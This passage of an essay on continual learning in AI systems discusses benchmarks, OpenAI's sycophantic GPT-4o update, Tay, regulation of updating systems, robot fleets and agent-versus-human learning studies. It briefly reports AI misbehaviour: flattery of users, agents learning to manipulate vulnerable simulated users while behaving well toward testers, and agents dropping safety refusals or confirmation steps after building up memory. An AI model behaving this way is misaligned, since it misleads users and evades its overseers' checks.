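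**Users who couldn't see the result** misled even a judge that interpreted them correctly. In a customer-service benchmark, a simulated customer talks to the agent but can't inspect the database where the agent makes its changes. One customer thanked the agent for cancelling all her flights, though it had not done so. The agent had failed in 80% of the conversations the judge accepted. Over 30 days, the success rate of a model with 1.7 billion weights fell from 23% to 4%.

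Using the true outcome didn't fully protect that model either, and its success rate fell to 13%. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline customers, whose tasks were easier for it. Its success rate rose from 28% to 35% on those tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telephone support, which it never practised. Learning only from successes can therefore narrow a model towards what it already does well, though this finding is tentative because it rests on three runs and small tests.

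Across 97 of the 14-day shopping runs, final scores tended to be lower when failures made up a larger share of the lessons (rank correlation −0.81). This link is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces more failures to learn from. The first night is better evidence, since all runs began at about the same level. In seven of the 20 runs with a separate judge, the model learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven runs ended with a score of 3 or below.

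These models were tiny, and they learned little in the shop beyond completing a purchase. They bought something on 19% of test requests at the start and on 99% after learning from true scores, but the products matched the requests no better than before. It might take more examples to teach a subtler skill, or to destroy it. Larger models might also be better at judging themselves.

The results still help explain why coding is a favourable case for premise 4. Programmers can run the code they receive, and they don't keep an edit just to be polite. Kongsilp similarly suggests that shops could learn from returns and cancellations instead of thanks. But a programmer will keep an edit with a security flaw if she doesn't notice the flaw. The client planning a second shop is in a worse position, because she will thank her adviser long before she can see how the advice turned out.

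### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. The model praised poor ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trained and released GPT-4o updates one at a time, so this is a case of a company retraining a model on user data, not of a model learning continuously. This update combined several changes, including a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believed that user ratings had probably increased the flattery, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

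An invented example illustrates how a useful signal can do this. Suppose an honest answer earns 8 from the main reward and 5 from user ratings, while a flattering answer earns 6 and 9. If $w$ is the weight on user ratings, the totals are

$$R_{\text{honest}} = 8 + 5w, \qquad R_{\text{flattering}} = 6 + 9w$$

Training favours the honest answer when $w$ is below 0.5 and flattery when it is above 0.5, even though the two signals stay the same. OpenAI has not published its actual weights.

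Before the release, the results of OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and people who tried the updated model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that specifically measured flattery for this release, and it gave more weight to the users' reaction. It later called that the wrong decision. A/B tests like this one and Cursor's measure whether users are pleased, so they can't detect a fault that users like.

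A company's interests can make the problem worse. Social media feeds already adapt to each user in real time. Transformer quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who fears that a fast, personalised feedback loop to a company's AI system would make harms like those of social media possible.

### What is known about Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of a system that users corrupted by teaching it. Microsoft released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day, after it posted racist and other abusive messages. Two days later, in *Learning from Tay's introduction*, Peter Lee of Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. Microsoft had tested the chatbot beforehand, but he said the company had overlooked this kind of attack.

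Much less is publicly known about how Tay learned. Microsoft told users that Tay would get smarter the more they talked to it, and said it had built the chatbot from public data and material written by its staff, including comedians. Journalists found that some of the worst posts came from a feature that repeated whatever a user typed after "repeat after me". Copying a sentence on request requires no learning. The offensive replies that were not direct copies could have come from the original data, stored conversations or a change in the model.

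Microsoft never published enough technical detail about its chatbot Tay for outsiders to tell whether Tay's weights changed or whether one user's messages affected its replies to another. The popular account that abusive messages retrained Tay within hours is therefore unconfirmed, which makes the incident weak evidence about continual learning. It is still good evidence that some members of the public will attack a system if they can influence what it says.

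### A test describes the version tested

OpenAI could withdraw its update because it still had the previous version and knew what had changed. A safety test of a system that learns all the time quickly goes out of date, because testers examine the system with weights $\theta_n$ and stored state $s_n$, while users $k$ updates later get one with $\theta_{n+k}$ and $s_{n+k}$.

Yejin Choi raised a related problem when she warned about old safety tests at Davos in January 2026. She said that machine learning students learn that mixing training and testing is "almost a sin", because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. As Transformer explains her argument, a model that keeps learning after its release breaks this rule. It might, for example, learn from conversations in which users discuss the test, so even a new result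 might be misleading.

Testing every version, as Cursor did, solves part of the problem. A release every five hours amounts to 1,752 versions a year. If each had an independent chance of one in a thousand of containing a serious fault that the tests miss, the chance of at least one such fault in a year would be

$$1 - 0.999^{1752} \approx 83\%$$

A later update might remove the fault within hours or build on it. Tests for frequent releases therefore have to be both fast and much more reliable than tests for yearly releases.

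Several experiments have found that safety can get worse while an agent learns to do its job. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues tested agents that improve themselves, including a coding agent that at first refused about 99% of requests for harmful programs. After it had built up a memory of its past work, it refused about 54%. Nobody had attacked it or trained it to be less careful. The Claude models whose notes led them to stop asking for confirmation are a similar case. In both cases the weights stayed fixed, so a company that retested only when the weights changed would have missed the problem.

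Average scores can hide such a change. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else, so a tester who did not seem vulnerable would have found little wrong.

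### Approving changes in advance

Regulators have usually approved a product in a fixed form, but European and American rules now allow some changes after approval. The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to show that the systems meet its requirements before they go on sale. A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, which the Act defines as a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

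For systems that continue to learn, the Act exempts changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the first assessment. A provider might state that its hiring software will retrain each month on new applications and describe how much its performance may change. Retraining within that plan would not require a new assessment, but using the software to decide on dismissals would. The Act also requires providers to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become the data it learns from next. Hiring software that learned only from the people it had selected would risk creating such a loop. Most coding assistants fall outside the high-risk category, so these provisions would not usually apply to a system like Composer.

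The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar method for medical devices. In 2022, Congress gave it explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device, and the agency published its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. For instance, software that detects an irregular heartbeat might retrain on recordings from a new sensor, as long as it still met a stated accuracy on a separate set of patients. The manufacturer doesn't need to apply again for a change that follows the plan. The guidance allows both changes that the software makes automatically and changes that people install.

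Under both sets of rules, approval can cover the update procedure $U$, within limits, as well as the first version of the system. This suits a device with one purpose and a measurable result better than an assistant that learns many kinds of work from millions of people. A plan for updates can restrict only what its writers thought to measure. Cursor did not foresee that its reward would favour broken commands, and OpenAI's tests for the April update did not measure flattery, so a plan that relied on the same measurements would have allowed both changes.

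## What tireless operation, speed and copying add

Premise 5 is that a machine can get more practice than people can, because it can work without rest, work faster and pool what its copies learn. How much this matters depends on how much the extra practice improves the work, and simple arithmetic gives a first estimate.

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. A machine that never stops runs for 8,760, or 4.38 times as long, and $m$ copies multiply those hours by $m$. But a machine may need more experience than a person for the same gain. If it needs $k$ times as much, its advantage in useful practice is

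$$A = \frac{8760}{2000}\times\frac{m}{k}$$

With a thousand copies, $A$ is 4,380 if the machine learns as efficiently as a person. If it needs a thousand times as much experience, $A$ falls back to 4.38, because the copies only make up for its slower learning.

Practice also has diminishing returns. Suppose the error rate is proportional to the amount of practice raised to the power −0.3, an illustrative value. Halving the error rate then takes about ten times as much practice. The table shows a machine's error rate after one year as a percentage of the error rate of a person who started at the same level and also practised for a year.

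| Copies | Machine learns as efficiently as a person | Machine needs 1,000 times the experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 510% |
| 100 | 16% | 128% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 64% |

Working without rest therefore removes 36% of the errors, and running a thousand copies removes 92%. A single inefficient machine makes five times as many errors as the person, and it would take about 228 copies to match the person.

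### Measured practice curves

In 1959, E. R. F. W. Crossman compared cigar makers with different amounts of experience and found that speed kept rising through at least the first two years and well over a million cigars. Improvement with practice often fits a power law like the one above. But in 2000, Andrew Heathcote, Scott Brown and D. J. K. Mewhort reanalysed many such experiments and found that an exponential curve usually fits individual learners better. On that curve, each period of practice removes the same share of the remaining errors that practice can remove.

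The difference matters for premise 5. If a year of practice removes half of the removable errors, 4.38 years of practice removes about 95% of them. A thousand copies could then remove only the remaining 5%, and the machine's final level would depend mostly on the errors that no amount of practice removes.

Comparable curves for machines cover only a few trials. In the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 with corrections went from 26 successes in 97 tasks on the first trial to 48 on the fourth. Its failures fell from 71 to 49, roughly in proportion to the trial number raised to the power −0.27. Mistral Large had 9, 18, 16 and 23 successes on its four trials, which gives a power of about −0.12 for its failures. These are rough fits to repeated tasks, so they are weak evidence about work in general.

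### Robots that practise

The company Physical Intelligence has combined long operation with learning. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. The model first learned from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, and then from its own attempts at particular jobs, using a method called Recap.

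After each attempt, a person records whether it succeeded. A second network learns to predict how many steps remain until the job is done. Suppose it predicts 400 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 300. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so those movements score +50. If the second prediction is 380 instead, they score −30. The model trains on all the movements, each labelled good or bad. When the robot is working, the model always receives the "good" label, so it favours movements like those that accompanied faster progress.

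On the two hardest jobs, making espresso and folding varied laundry, practice on the robot more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates ended above 90% on every job except the varied laundry. The table shows the results of two rounds of practice in three other experiments.

| Job | Practice in each round | Result after two rounds |
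|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts without human corrections | Throughput up 50%; success above 90% after one round |
| Assembling and labelling boxes | 600 attempts alone, 360 with human corrections | Throughput doubled, after falling in the first round |
| Folding one shirt with the collar up | 600 attempts without human corrections | 97% success |

Amin and colleagues report that the trained robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. Physical Intelligence reports in its announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), that the espresso run lasted from 5:30am to 11:30pm, which is 18 hours, and that a robot assembled 59 boxes for a chocolate factory.

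The long runs show endurance but not learning on the job. The robot collects a batch of attempts, engineers retrain the model, and the robot goes back to work. Each round of retraining starts from the pretrained model, which Amin and colleagues found helps prevent drift. *Physical AI* (2026), a review of the field, notes that this cycle allows an independent check between updates. The cycle also depends on people to judge attempts, correct mistakes and reset the scene. If practice stops when they go home, most of the factor of 4.38 is lost.

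Physical Intelligence has since released newer models and methods, but companies still receive improvements mainly in batches. A firm that packs orders with robots, quoted by Physical Intelligence, says its robots perform better with each new generation of model, but it still keeps a remote team to intervene. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a test service that lets customers upload data and retrain its models themselves.

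### AlphaStar and sample efficiency

People who object to premise 5 usually argue that machines learn so inefficiently that extra hours and copies don't help much. They most often cite AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. AlphaStar learned first by imitating recorded human games and then by playing against other versions of itself.

One form of the objection understates how much faster people learn the game than AlphaStar. It puts the ratio at more than 2,500, based on 60,000 years of self-play for AlphaStar and 23 years of practice for a human professional. But a person would have to play 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35 to get 23 years of practice. For a professional with 10,000 hours of practice, or about 1.1 years of continuous play, the ratio is about 53,000.

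The figure for the machine is less certain. DeepMind reported up to 200 years of play for each agent in an earlier version in January 2019, so 60,000 years is probably the total for the many agents that trained against one another. Two hundred years is only about 175 times the professional's 10,000 hours. The total better reflects how much play it took to produce the final player, because each agent needed the others as opponents. Still, the "2,500 times" ratio may not hold for other machine learning systems.

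A company would need about 600 copies working all year to learn as much as one person if $k$ is 2,600, and about 12,000 copies if $k$ is 53,000. An employer that wants to teach its business to a machine would have to get that much experience from real work.

### What pretraining saves

AlphaStar learned one game, and the ratio may be much lower for a system that already knows related tasks. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, another Physical Intelligence study, tested this on driving in a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. They froze a large pretrained model and trained two small networks on a compressed summary of what it had worked out from the scene. One small network chooses the movement $a$, and the other predicts how well it will turn out, $Q$. Training looks for the movement that minimises

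$$-Q(x,a) + \beta\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2$$

where $x$ is the situation and $\tilde a$ is the movement that the large model suggests. The first term favours movements likely to succeed, and the second penalises straying far from the suggestion. The robot thus refines a reasonable attempt and doesn't have to search all possible movements.

Training took between 400 and 1,000 attempts per task, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. Success at inserting the screw rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot completed the hardest phase of each task up to three times as fast. In the Ethernet test, half of the trained robot's insertions were faster than every demonstration by expert human operators. The robot had learned, without being shown, to press and wiggle the plug when it caught.

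Two further tests suggest that much of the system's performance came from the prior training. When Xu and colleagues replaced the large model's summary with the output of an ordinary image-recognition network, throughput on the Ethernet task halved. Removing the penalty for departing from the large model's suggestions hurt performance even more.

The savings come after a large initial cost. If pretraining takes $P$ hours and each new task takes $c$ hours, the average cost of $N$ tasks is

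$$\frac{P}{N} + c$$

With 20,000 hours of pretraining and 10 hours per task, roughly the scale of these robots, learning one task takes 20,010 hours, but learning a thousand takes an average of 30 hours each. People also bring years of earlier experience to a new job, so it is fairer to compare the hours needed to learn the next task.

On that measure, the robot's few hours are not obviously worse than a person's. But each task also needed 1 to 10 hours of demonstrations, and people had to judge the attempts and decide when the small networks should take over. The large model could also already do most of each task. Pretraining therefore answers the objection for work that resembles what the model has seen, but much less well for new kinds of work.

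### Waiting for results

More copies don't make results arrive sooner. If a client's second shop takes six months to show whether it will be profitable, an adviser can apply a lesson, see the result and correct the lesson only twice a year. Over a period $T$ with a delay of $d$, the number of successive corrections is at most $T/d$, however many copies there are. Ten corrections that each build on the one before would therefore take at least five years.

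Copies can make each round more informative. If one plan in a hundred works, an adviser who tries one plan has a 1% chance of finding one that works, while a thousand copies trying different plans will almost certainly find one. Copies also reduce the effect of luck. A success rate measured on 10 shops has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, compared with up to 1.6 points for 1,000 shops. This gives copies an advantage over an accountant who sees only a few second shops in her career, and it is one reason Cursor collects billions of tokens of user reactions for each update.

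The cases have to exist, however. A firm with 500 clients has 500 year-ends to learn from, however many copies share the work.

Faster computation has a similar limit. If thinking takes up a share $f$ of a job's time and a machine thinks $s$ times as fast as a person, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If thinking takes up nine-tenths of a job, doing it 100 times as fast makes the whole job about nine times as fast. The job speeds up only 1.1 times if nine-tenths of it is waiting. The same applies to the robots in Xu and colleagues' study. If the hardest phase takes 20 seconds of a two-minute task, tripling its speed shortens the task by 11%.

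### How copies pool what they learn

Patel's argument depends on copies combining what they learn, and robot fleets now do this on a modest scale. The most direct method is to train one model on all the copies' experience and send that model to every copy.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 robots that share a model in this way. When one fails, the system takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the attempt ended. It then searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments and trains more often on the best matches, typically ten. A robot that drops a phone can learn from another that handled the same situation well.

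On robots that had not collected any of the data, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, or from 25 failures in 120 trials to 2. Larger fleets generally did better with the same practice time per robot, which is direct evidence that pooling helps. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but the fleet lost only 1.3% of total robot time because the other robots kept working. People still had to judge each attempt and reset the scene.

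A fleet also encounters rare problems more often. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Learning while Deploying*. They used a fleet of 16 two-armed robots to train one model on eight tasks, including restocking groceries and making tea. The model reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world practice. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 hours, a person working full time would encounter it about twice a year, while 16 robots working around the clock would encounter it about 140 times.

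Copies can also specialise before they pool what they have learned. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that a single model trained partly on the experience of the company's separate espresso, laundry and box-building models matched or exceeded each of them. Simply merging the data did not work well, so the engineers had to label each record with details such as speed and quality, which let the model learn from clumsy attempts without copying them. These are the company's own measurements.

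Averaging is an alternative when the raw records have to stay where they are. Each copy trains on its own data and sends back only the change in its weights, and a central server averages the changes:

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta\theta_n^{(i)}$$

The earlier two-weight network shows the drawback. It predicts $w_1$ days for supplier A, which takes two days, and $w_1 + w_2$ for supplier B, which takes six. Starting from (0, 0), a copy trained only on A moves to (2, 0), and a copy trained only on B moves to (3, 3). Their average, (2.5, 1.5), predicts 2.5 days for A and 4 for B, both wrong. Repeating the cycle gradually brings the weights to (2, 4), which is right for both suppliers, but training on the combined data would have reached those weights directly.

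A shared memory requires no training, because every copy can read a note as soon as one of them saves it. Tablan and colleagues tested whether notes also work for a different model. Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each built up notes from corrections, and then each model read the other's notes without changing them.

| Reader | Success without notes | Success with the other model's notes | Gain (95% interval) |
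|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.064 | 0.289 | +0.224 (0.160 to 0.289) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.248 | 0.314 | +0.066 (0.018 to 0.119) |

Mistral Large gained more because it had more to learn. Claude Sonnet 5 had solved 49 tasks that Mistral Large never solved without notes, while Mistral Large had solved only 7 that Claude Sonnet 5 never did. Claude Sonnet 5's notes raised Mistral Large's success rate on those 49 tasks by about 31 percentage points. Mistral Large's notes raised Claude Sonnet 5's success rate on the other 7 by about 32 points, though 7 tasks are too few for a precise figure. Mistral Large also did better with Claude Sonnet 5's notes than while building its own, when its success rate was 0.170.

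One agent's experience can therefore immediately help another, even a stronger model, at least on tasks the first agent has already encountered.

### Limits on pooling

Many customers will not let their data into a shared pool. Tablan and colleagues' agents are instructed to save the general pattern and leave out names and account numbers, but a general rule can still reveal a secret if only one client follows it. Averaged updates can also reveal something about the records behind them. The safest arrangement is a separate pool for each client, but each copy then has much less experience to learn from. If a thousand copies are split evenly among 100 clients, each pool has ten copies, and $A$ falls from 4,380 to 44. In the illustrative case where a machine learns as efficiently as a person, its errors would then be 32% of the person's instead of 8%.

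Even when clients agree to share, their local rules may conflict. If one shop accepts returns for 30 days and another for 90, each rule has to name its shop and is no use to the others. Notes can also carry the habits of the model that wrote them. Tablan and colleagues cite the developers of an earlier system, MemCollab, who found that copying one model's notes directly to another can make the second model perform worse than it would with no notes. In Tablan and colleagues' own experiment, Mistral Large solved 13 tasks without notes and only 10 of those 13 with notes from corrections, a loss small enough to be chance.

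Copies also share their mistakes. If each of $m$ copies makes an estimate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the average is only as reliable as that of

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent estimates. A thousand copies that predict the profits of a second shop, with a correlation of just 0.1, are worth about ten independent advisers. Real copies have the same weights and may read the same notes, so their errors could be much more alike than that.

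Pooling makes this worse when a lesson is wrong. A bad update reaches the clients of every copy at once, whereas an accountant who learns the wrong lesson misleads only her own clients. A company can reduce the risk by giving each update to a few copies first and comparing them with the rest. This catches faults that appear quickly, but a one-week trial would miss a fault in advice whose effects take six months to appear.

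## How well current agents learn compared with people

AI agents can work without rest and in many copies, which multiplies whatever they learn from each attempt. Their advantage over people therefore depends on how much one agent learns from a few attempts, which several research groups measured directly in 2026. Nearly all the agents they tested kept their weights fixed and learned through context and notes.

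### Telling learning from prior knowledge

Suppose an agent answers 80 of 100 questions about a company's database correctly. It could get that score by working out the database's quirks from the first few questions, or by knowing from its training how such databases usually look.

Asawa (2026), in *Beyond Static Intelligence*, explains how *Continual Learning Bench* separates the two by running each agent twice. In one run the agent keeps everything it has stored, and in the other the experimenters reset it before every task. The gain on task $i$ is the difference in reward:

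$$G_i = R_i^{\text{kept}} - R_i^{\text{reset}}$$

An agent that scores 80 with its memory and 78 without it has gained 2 points from experience. An agent that scores 60 with its memory and 35 without it has gained 25 points, so it is the better learner, even though it ranks second by score.

To test continual learning, tasks need to share something a model doesn't already know, and the agent needs feedback from which to learn it. Asawa says that running an ordinary benchmark's questions in a row would not work, because they are designed to be independent of each other. In the continual learning benchmark's database task, an agent that has learned how the tables fit together needs fewer queries to answer each new question. Partway through, the experimenters rename columns and change formats, so the agent also has to notice which of its knowledge is out of date.

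Agents that kept their whole history in the input topped the first leaderboard, ahead of more elaborate and expensive memory systems. They also did best when Asawa took cost into account, though he accepts that the tasks may have been too short to show the limits of this approach. Some failures were elementary. One model predicted sales that were too high, lowered its predictions until they were too low, and then went back to its first mistake instead of trying something in between.

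### Twenty games with invented rules

Li, Qiu and colleagues tried to rule out prior knowledge in *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026) by inventing 20 text games whose rules are new or contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but hard work doesn't. The player sees a goal and a list of possible actions but has to discover the rules by playing.

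Each complete game is an episode. Agents can carry experience from one episode to the next, and each agent starts from scratch three times. Fifteen games run for five episodes, while the five hardest run for ten and count three times as much in the averages. Scores are percentages of a reference score, which in 14 games is the proven maximum.

The benchmark has four measures. Suppose an agent scores 20, 30, 50, 40 and 60 in five episodes. Its peak is 60 and its mean is 40. Its learning gain is the average of the last two scores minus the average of the first two, or $50 - 25 = 25$ points (the ten-episode games use three scores at each end). Its learning slope is the slope of the straight line that best fits the scores $y_t$:

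$$\frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)(y_t-\bar y)}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2} = \frac{90}{10} = 9 \text{ points per episode}$$

The table shows results for some leading agents and for people. OpenCode is an open-source harness that gives a model files and a command line, and Claude Code is Anthropic's harness.

| Player | Peak | Mean | Learning gain | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 27.1 | 6.59 |
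| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 23.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 23.8 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 21.3 | 5.13 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max in OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | 25.2 | 6.30 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 21.6 | 7.33 |
| Top five people in each game | 75.1 | 47.1 | 17.1 | 4.62 |
| All participants | 43.6 | 31.2 | 10.4 | 2.72 |

The best people reached a higher peak than any agent and improved faster from one episode to the next. Opus 5.5 had a higher mean, so it played well more consistently. Both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra beat the top five people on all four measures.

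Small differences in slope mean little. A player that starts at 80 can't gain more than 20 points, so a quick learner that works out most of the rules in its first episode gets a shallow slope. Differences could also be due to chance. Qwen 3.8 Max's slope is 1.08 higher than Opus 5.5's, but with three runs per game the standard errors are about 0.7 and 0.5.

### Which people the agents faced

Between 21 and 30 college students played each game. Li and colleagues picked the top players separately for each game, by peak score, so the "best person" scores in the table may come from 20 different people.

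Picking winners in this way inflates their scores. If 25 equally skilled players had peak scores that varied only by luck, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 15, the highest of the 25 would average almost 80. The agents' scores are averages over three runs, with no such selection. In one game about discovering chemical recipes, the best person had a perfect score from the first episode and so could not improve.

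Comparing an average run with an average participant is fairer. The average Opus 5.5 run peaked at 80.1, nearly twice the average participant's 43.6, and its learning gain was 23.0, more than twice the participant's 10.4. The model played the same number of episodes as the participants, whereas AlphaStar needed thousands of times more practice than people do. Opus 5.5 probably needed less practice because it already had broad training, much as the students had their schooling.

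Even this comparison isn't quite fair. The students could not use code or AI tools, while an agent in OpenCode could write a program to work out the rules. All the students were paid to take part, but only the highest scorers got bonuses, so a student who was doing badly had little reason to keep trying. Someone learning a job she relies on for income might do better than the average participant.

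The peak is also a poor measure of learning. When Li and colleagues ran Opus 5 with no memory between episodes, its peak was still 53.4, higher than the average participant's. It reached that score by reasoning within a single game and having several tries. Its learning gain was −5.1, so it didn't improve.

That memoryless version also makes it possible to apply Asawa's method to these games. Opus 5's mean was 36.6 without memory and 48.2 with complete records of earlier episodes in its input, a difference of 11.6 points. For Kimi K3, the difference was 16.1 points. These differences are the study's best evidence that agents learn from experience. No equivalent measurement exists for people, because experimenters can't erase a student's memory between games.

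### Records, summaries and harnesses

Li and colleagues compared several ways for a model to use past experience. The simplest puts the full record of past episodes into its input. Others have the model write lessons, save successful procedures or rewrite its own instructions after each episode.

With Kimi K3, full records did best or tied for best on all four measures. With Opus 5, they came third on peak, at 60.9, behind EvoTest, which rewrites the model's instructions (66.1), and Reflexion, which writes lessons (64.8). Averaged over three models, full records had the highest mean, gain and slope, while Reflexion had the highest peak. Full records are therefore a strong default, though not the best on every measure. In the puzzle experiments, GPT-5.4 likewise did better with original records than with lessons.

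One run shows how a summary can do harm. In a game about combining gems, an agent using EvoTest with Opus 5 tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag. Its rewritten instructions then prohibited fusing any higher-grade gems, including pairs it had not tried. It scored 83 out of a possible 791 in each of its last three episodes. A full record would have contained only one failed fusion, so the agent could have drawn a narrower conclusion later. Li and colleagues point out that a single case doesn't prove that summarising explains the difference in averages.

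The harness mattered about as much as the model. Moving Opus 5 from OpenCode to Claude Code raised its peak from 74.5 to 81.8 and its slope from 5.13 to 6.59. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenCode to Codex, OpenAI's own harness, raised its peak from 57.0 to 74.3. The weights were identical in each comparison, so a test of this kind measures how well a whole system learns. Opus 5.5's score of 80.1 may understate its ability, since the study gives no result for it in Claude Code.

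### How people and agents explored

People varied their play more. To measure this, Li and colleagues compared each episode's sequence of actions with the next. If two games have lengths $|a|$ and $|b|$, and $M$ actions match, their similarity is

$$\frac{2M}{|a|+|b|}$$

Two games of ten actions each, with six in common, would have an overlap score of 0.6. The top three people in each game averaged 0.54, and agents averaged 0.66. After a drop in game score, the people set a new personal best in the next episode 13 times out of 39 (33%), and the agents did so 52 times out of 238 (22%).

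The researchers suggest that people are more willing to try a new strategy, while agents repeat one that works. The numbers support this only weakly. They cover only the ten games in which nothing changes between episodes. The comparison used Opus 5 agents with the six memory methods, including one that keeps no memory, and left out the stronger OpenCode and Claude Code agents. The people were included because they had high peaks, which makes a new personal best more likely. With only 39 drops, the gap between 33% and 22% could also be due to chance.

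The game logs contain clear examples of agents that stopped exploring too early. In the gem game, Opus 5 in OpenCode failed once to combine two grade-three gems, decided that such gems could never combine, and kept repeating a plan worth 426 of the possible 791.

People had the opposite weakness in a game that involves testing a machine and predicting what it will do. The two students with the highest peaks ran 75 and 57 tests over five episodes, but almost none in the last two. An Opus 5 agent wrote a program to search for the machine's formula, then another to check whether any other formula would fit, and scored 100 both times. The students may have tested less because they were tired, bored or confident, but an agent that doesn't tire has an advantage in careful testing.

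### Keeping the rule when the surface changes

An agent can improve at a repeated game by memorising which moves worked. To see whether agents learned something more general, Li and colleagues used ten games in which the characters, menus or layouts change every episode while the rules stay the same. They then ran the same games with these features fixed and compared how quickly the agents improved in each version.

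| Agent | Slope when nothing changes | Slope when the surface changes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Kimi K3 in OpenCode | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |

Claude Sonnet 5 improved the fastest of these four when it could repeat its earlier actions, but its rate of improvement fell by more than half when it couldn't. In the office game, where each episode brings new bosses to please, Opus 5 had learned that the objects on a boss's desk reveal what the boss likes. It used that clue immediately with new bosses and scored 137, the maximum. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss's preferences from scratch and scored 67.

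This is a small example of cumulative learning, which the banking agents did not show on new tasks. The tasks may explain the difference, since the bosses all follow one rule and the banking requests had little in common. Real jobs probably fall in between. The study has no comparable figures for people, so it can't show whether people carry rules over to new tasks better than Opus 5 does.

### Ladders of professional tasks

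Games make it easy to invent new rules, but they are unlike most paid work. *Continual Learning Exam*, also from October 2026, uses assignments that more than 50 professionals based on their own jobs, covering 89 roles. It contains 120 ladders of five levels each, and each level can draw on work from earlier ones. In one ladder, a chip team depends on an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists the later bug fixes that affect the team's chips. It then measures the effect of one bug, adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares a security review and writes a notice for customers.

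An agent has to pass each level to unlock the next. If it fails, the ladder ends and the remaining levels count as failures. The agents worked through the ladders in a fixed order and kept their notes from one ladder to the next. In one run, they could submit only one attempt at each level. In the other, an agent that failed was told which broad part of its work had fallen short and could revise it once.

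Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did best of 17 combinations of model and harness. It completed 42.2% of the 600 levels with one submission and 47.7% with feedback and a revision. The median improvement was 5.3 percentage points. The table shows Opus 5's results at successive levels of the ladders in the run with revisions.

| Level | Ladders that reached it | Ladders that passed it | Pass rate among those that reached it |
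|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 103 | 86% |
| 2 | 103 | 68 | 66% |
| 3 | 68 | 47 | 69% |
| 4 | 47 | 40 | 85% |
| 5 | 40 | 28 | 70% |

The locked levels make it impossible to read learning off the total. Suppose an agent learns nothing at all and passes any level it reaches with probability $p$. The share of levels it completes is

$$\frac{p + p^2 + p^3 + p^4 + p^5}{5}$$

With $p = 0.76$, this comes to 47%, almost exactly Opus 5's result. An agent that learned a lot but started with less skill could score much lower, because an agent that fails the first level also loses the other four.

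Pass rates at later levels don't show whether agents are learning either. Across the 17 combinations, the median pass rate among ladders that reached the next level rose from 55% at level 2 to 80% at level 5. The rise could reflect learning, but it could equally reflect selection, because the ladders that survive to level 5 are those that suit the agent best. Later levels also have more requirements, which would lower pass rates. The average number grows from about 19 at level 1 to 37 at level 5, and a submission must meet every one. An agent that met each requirement 98% of the time would pass 68% of submissions with 19 requirements and 47% of those with 37, without having become any worse.

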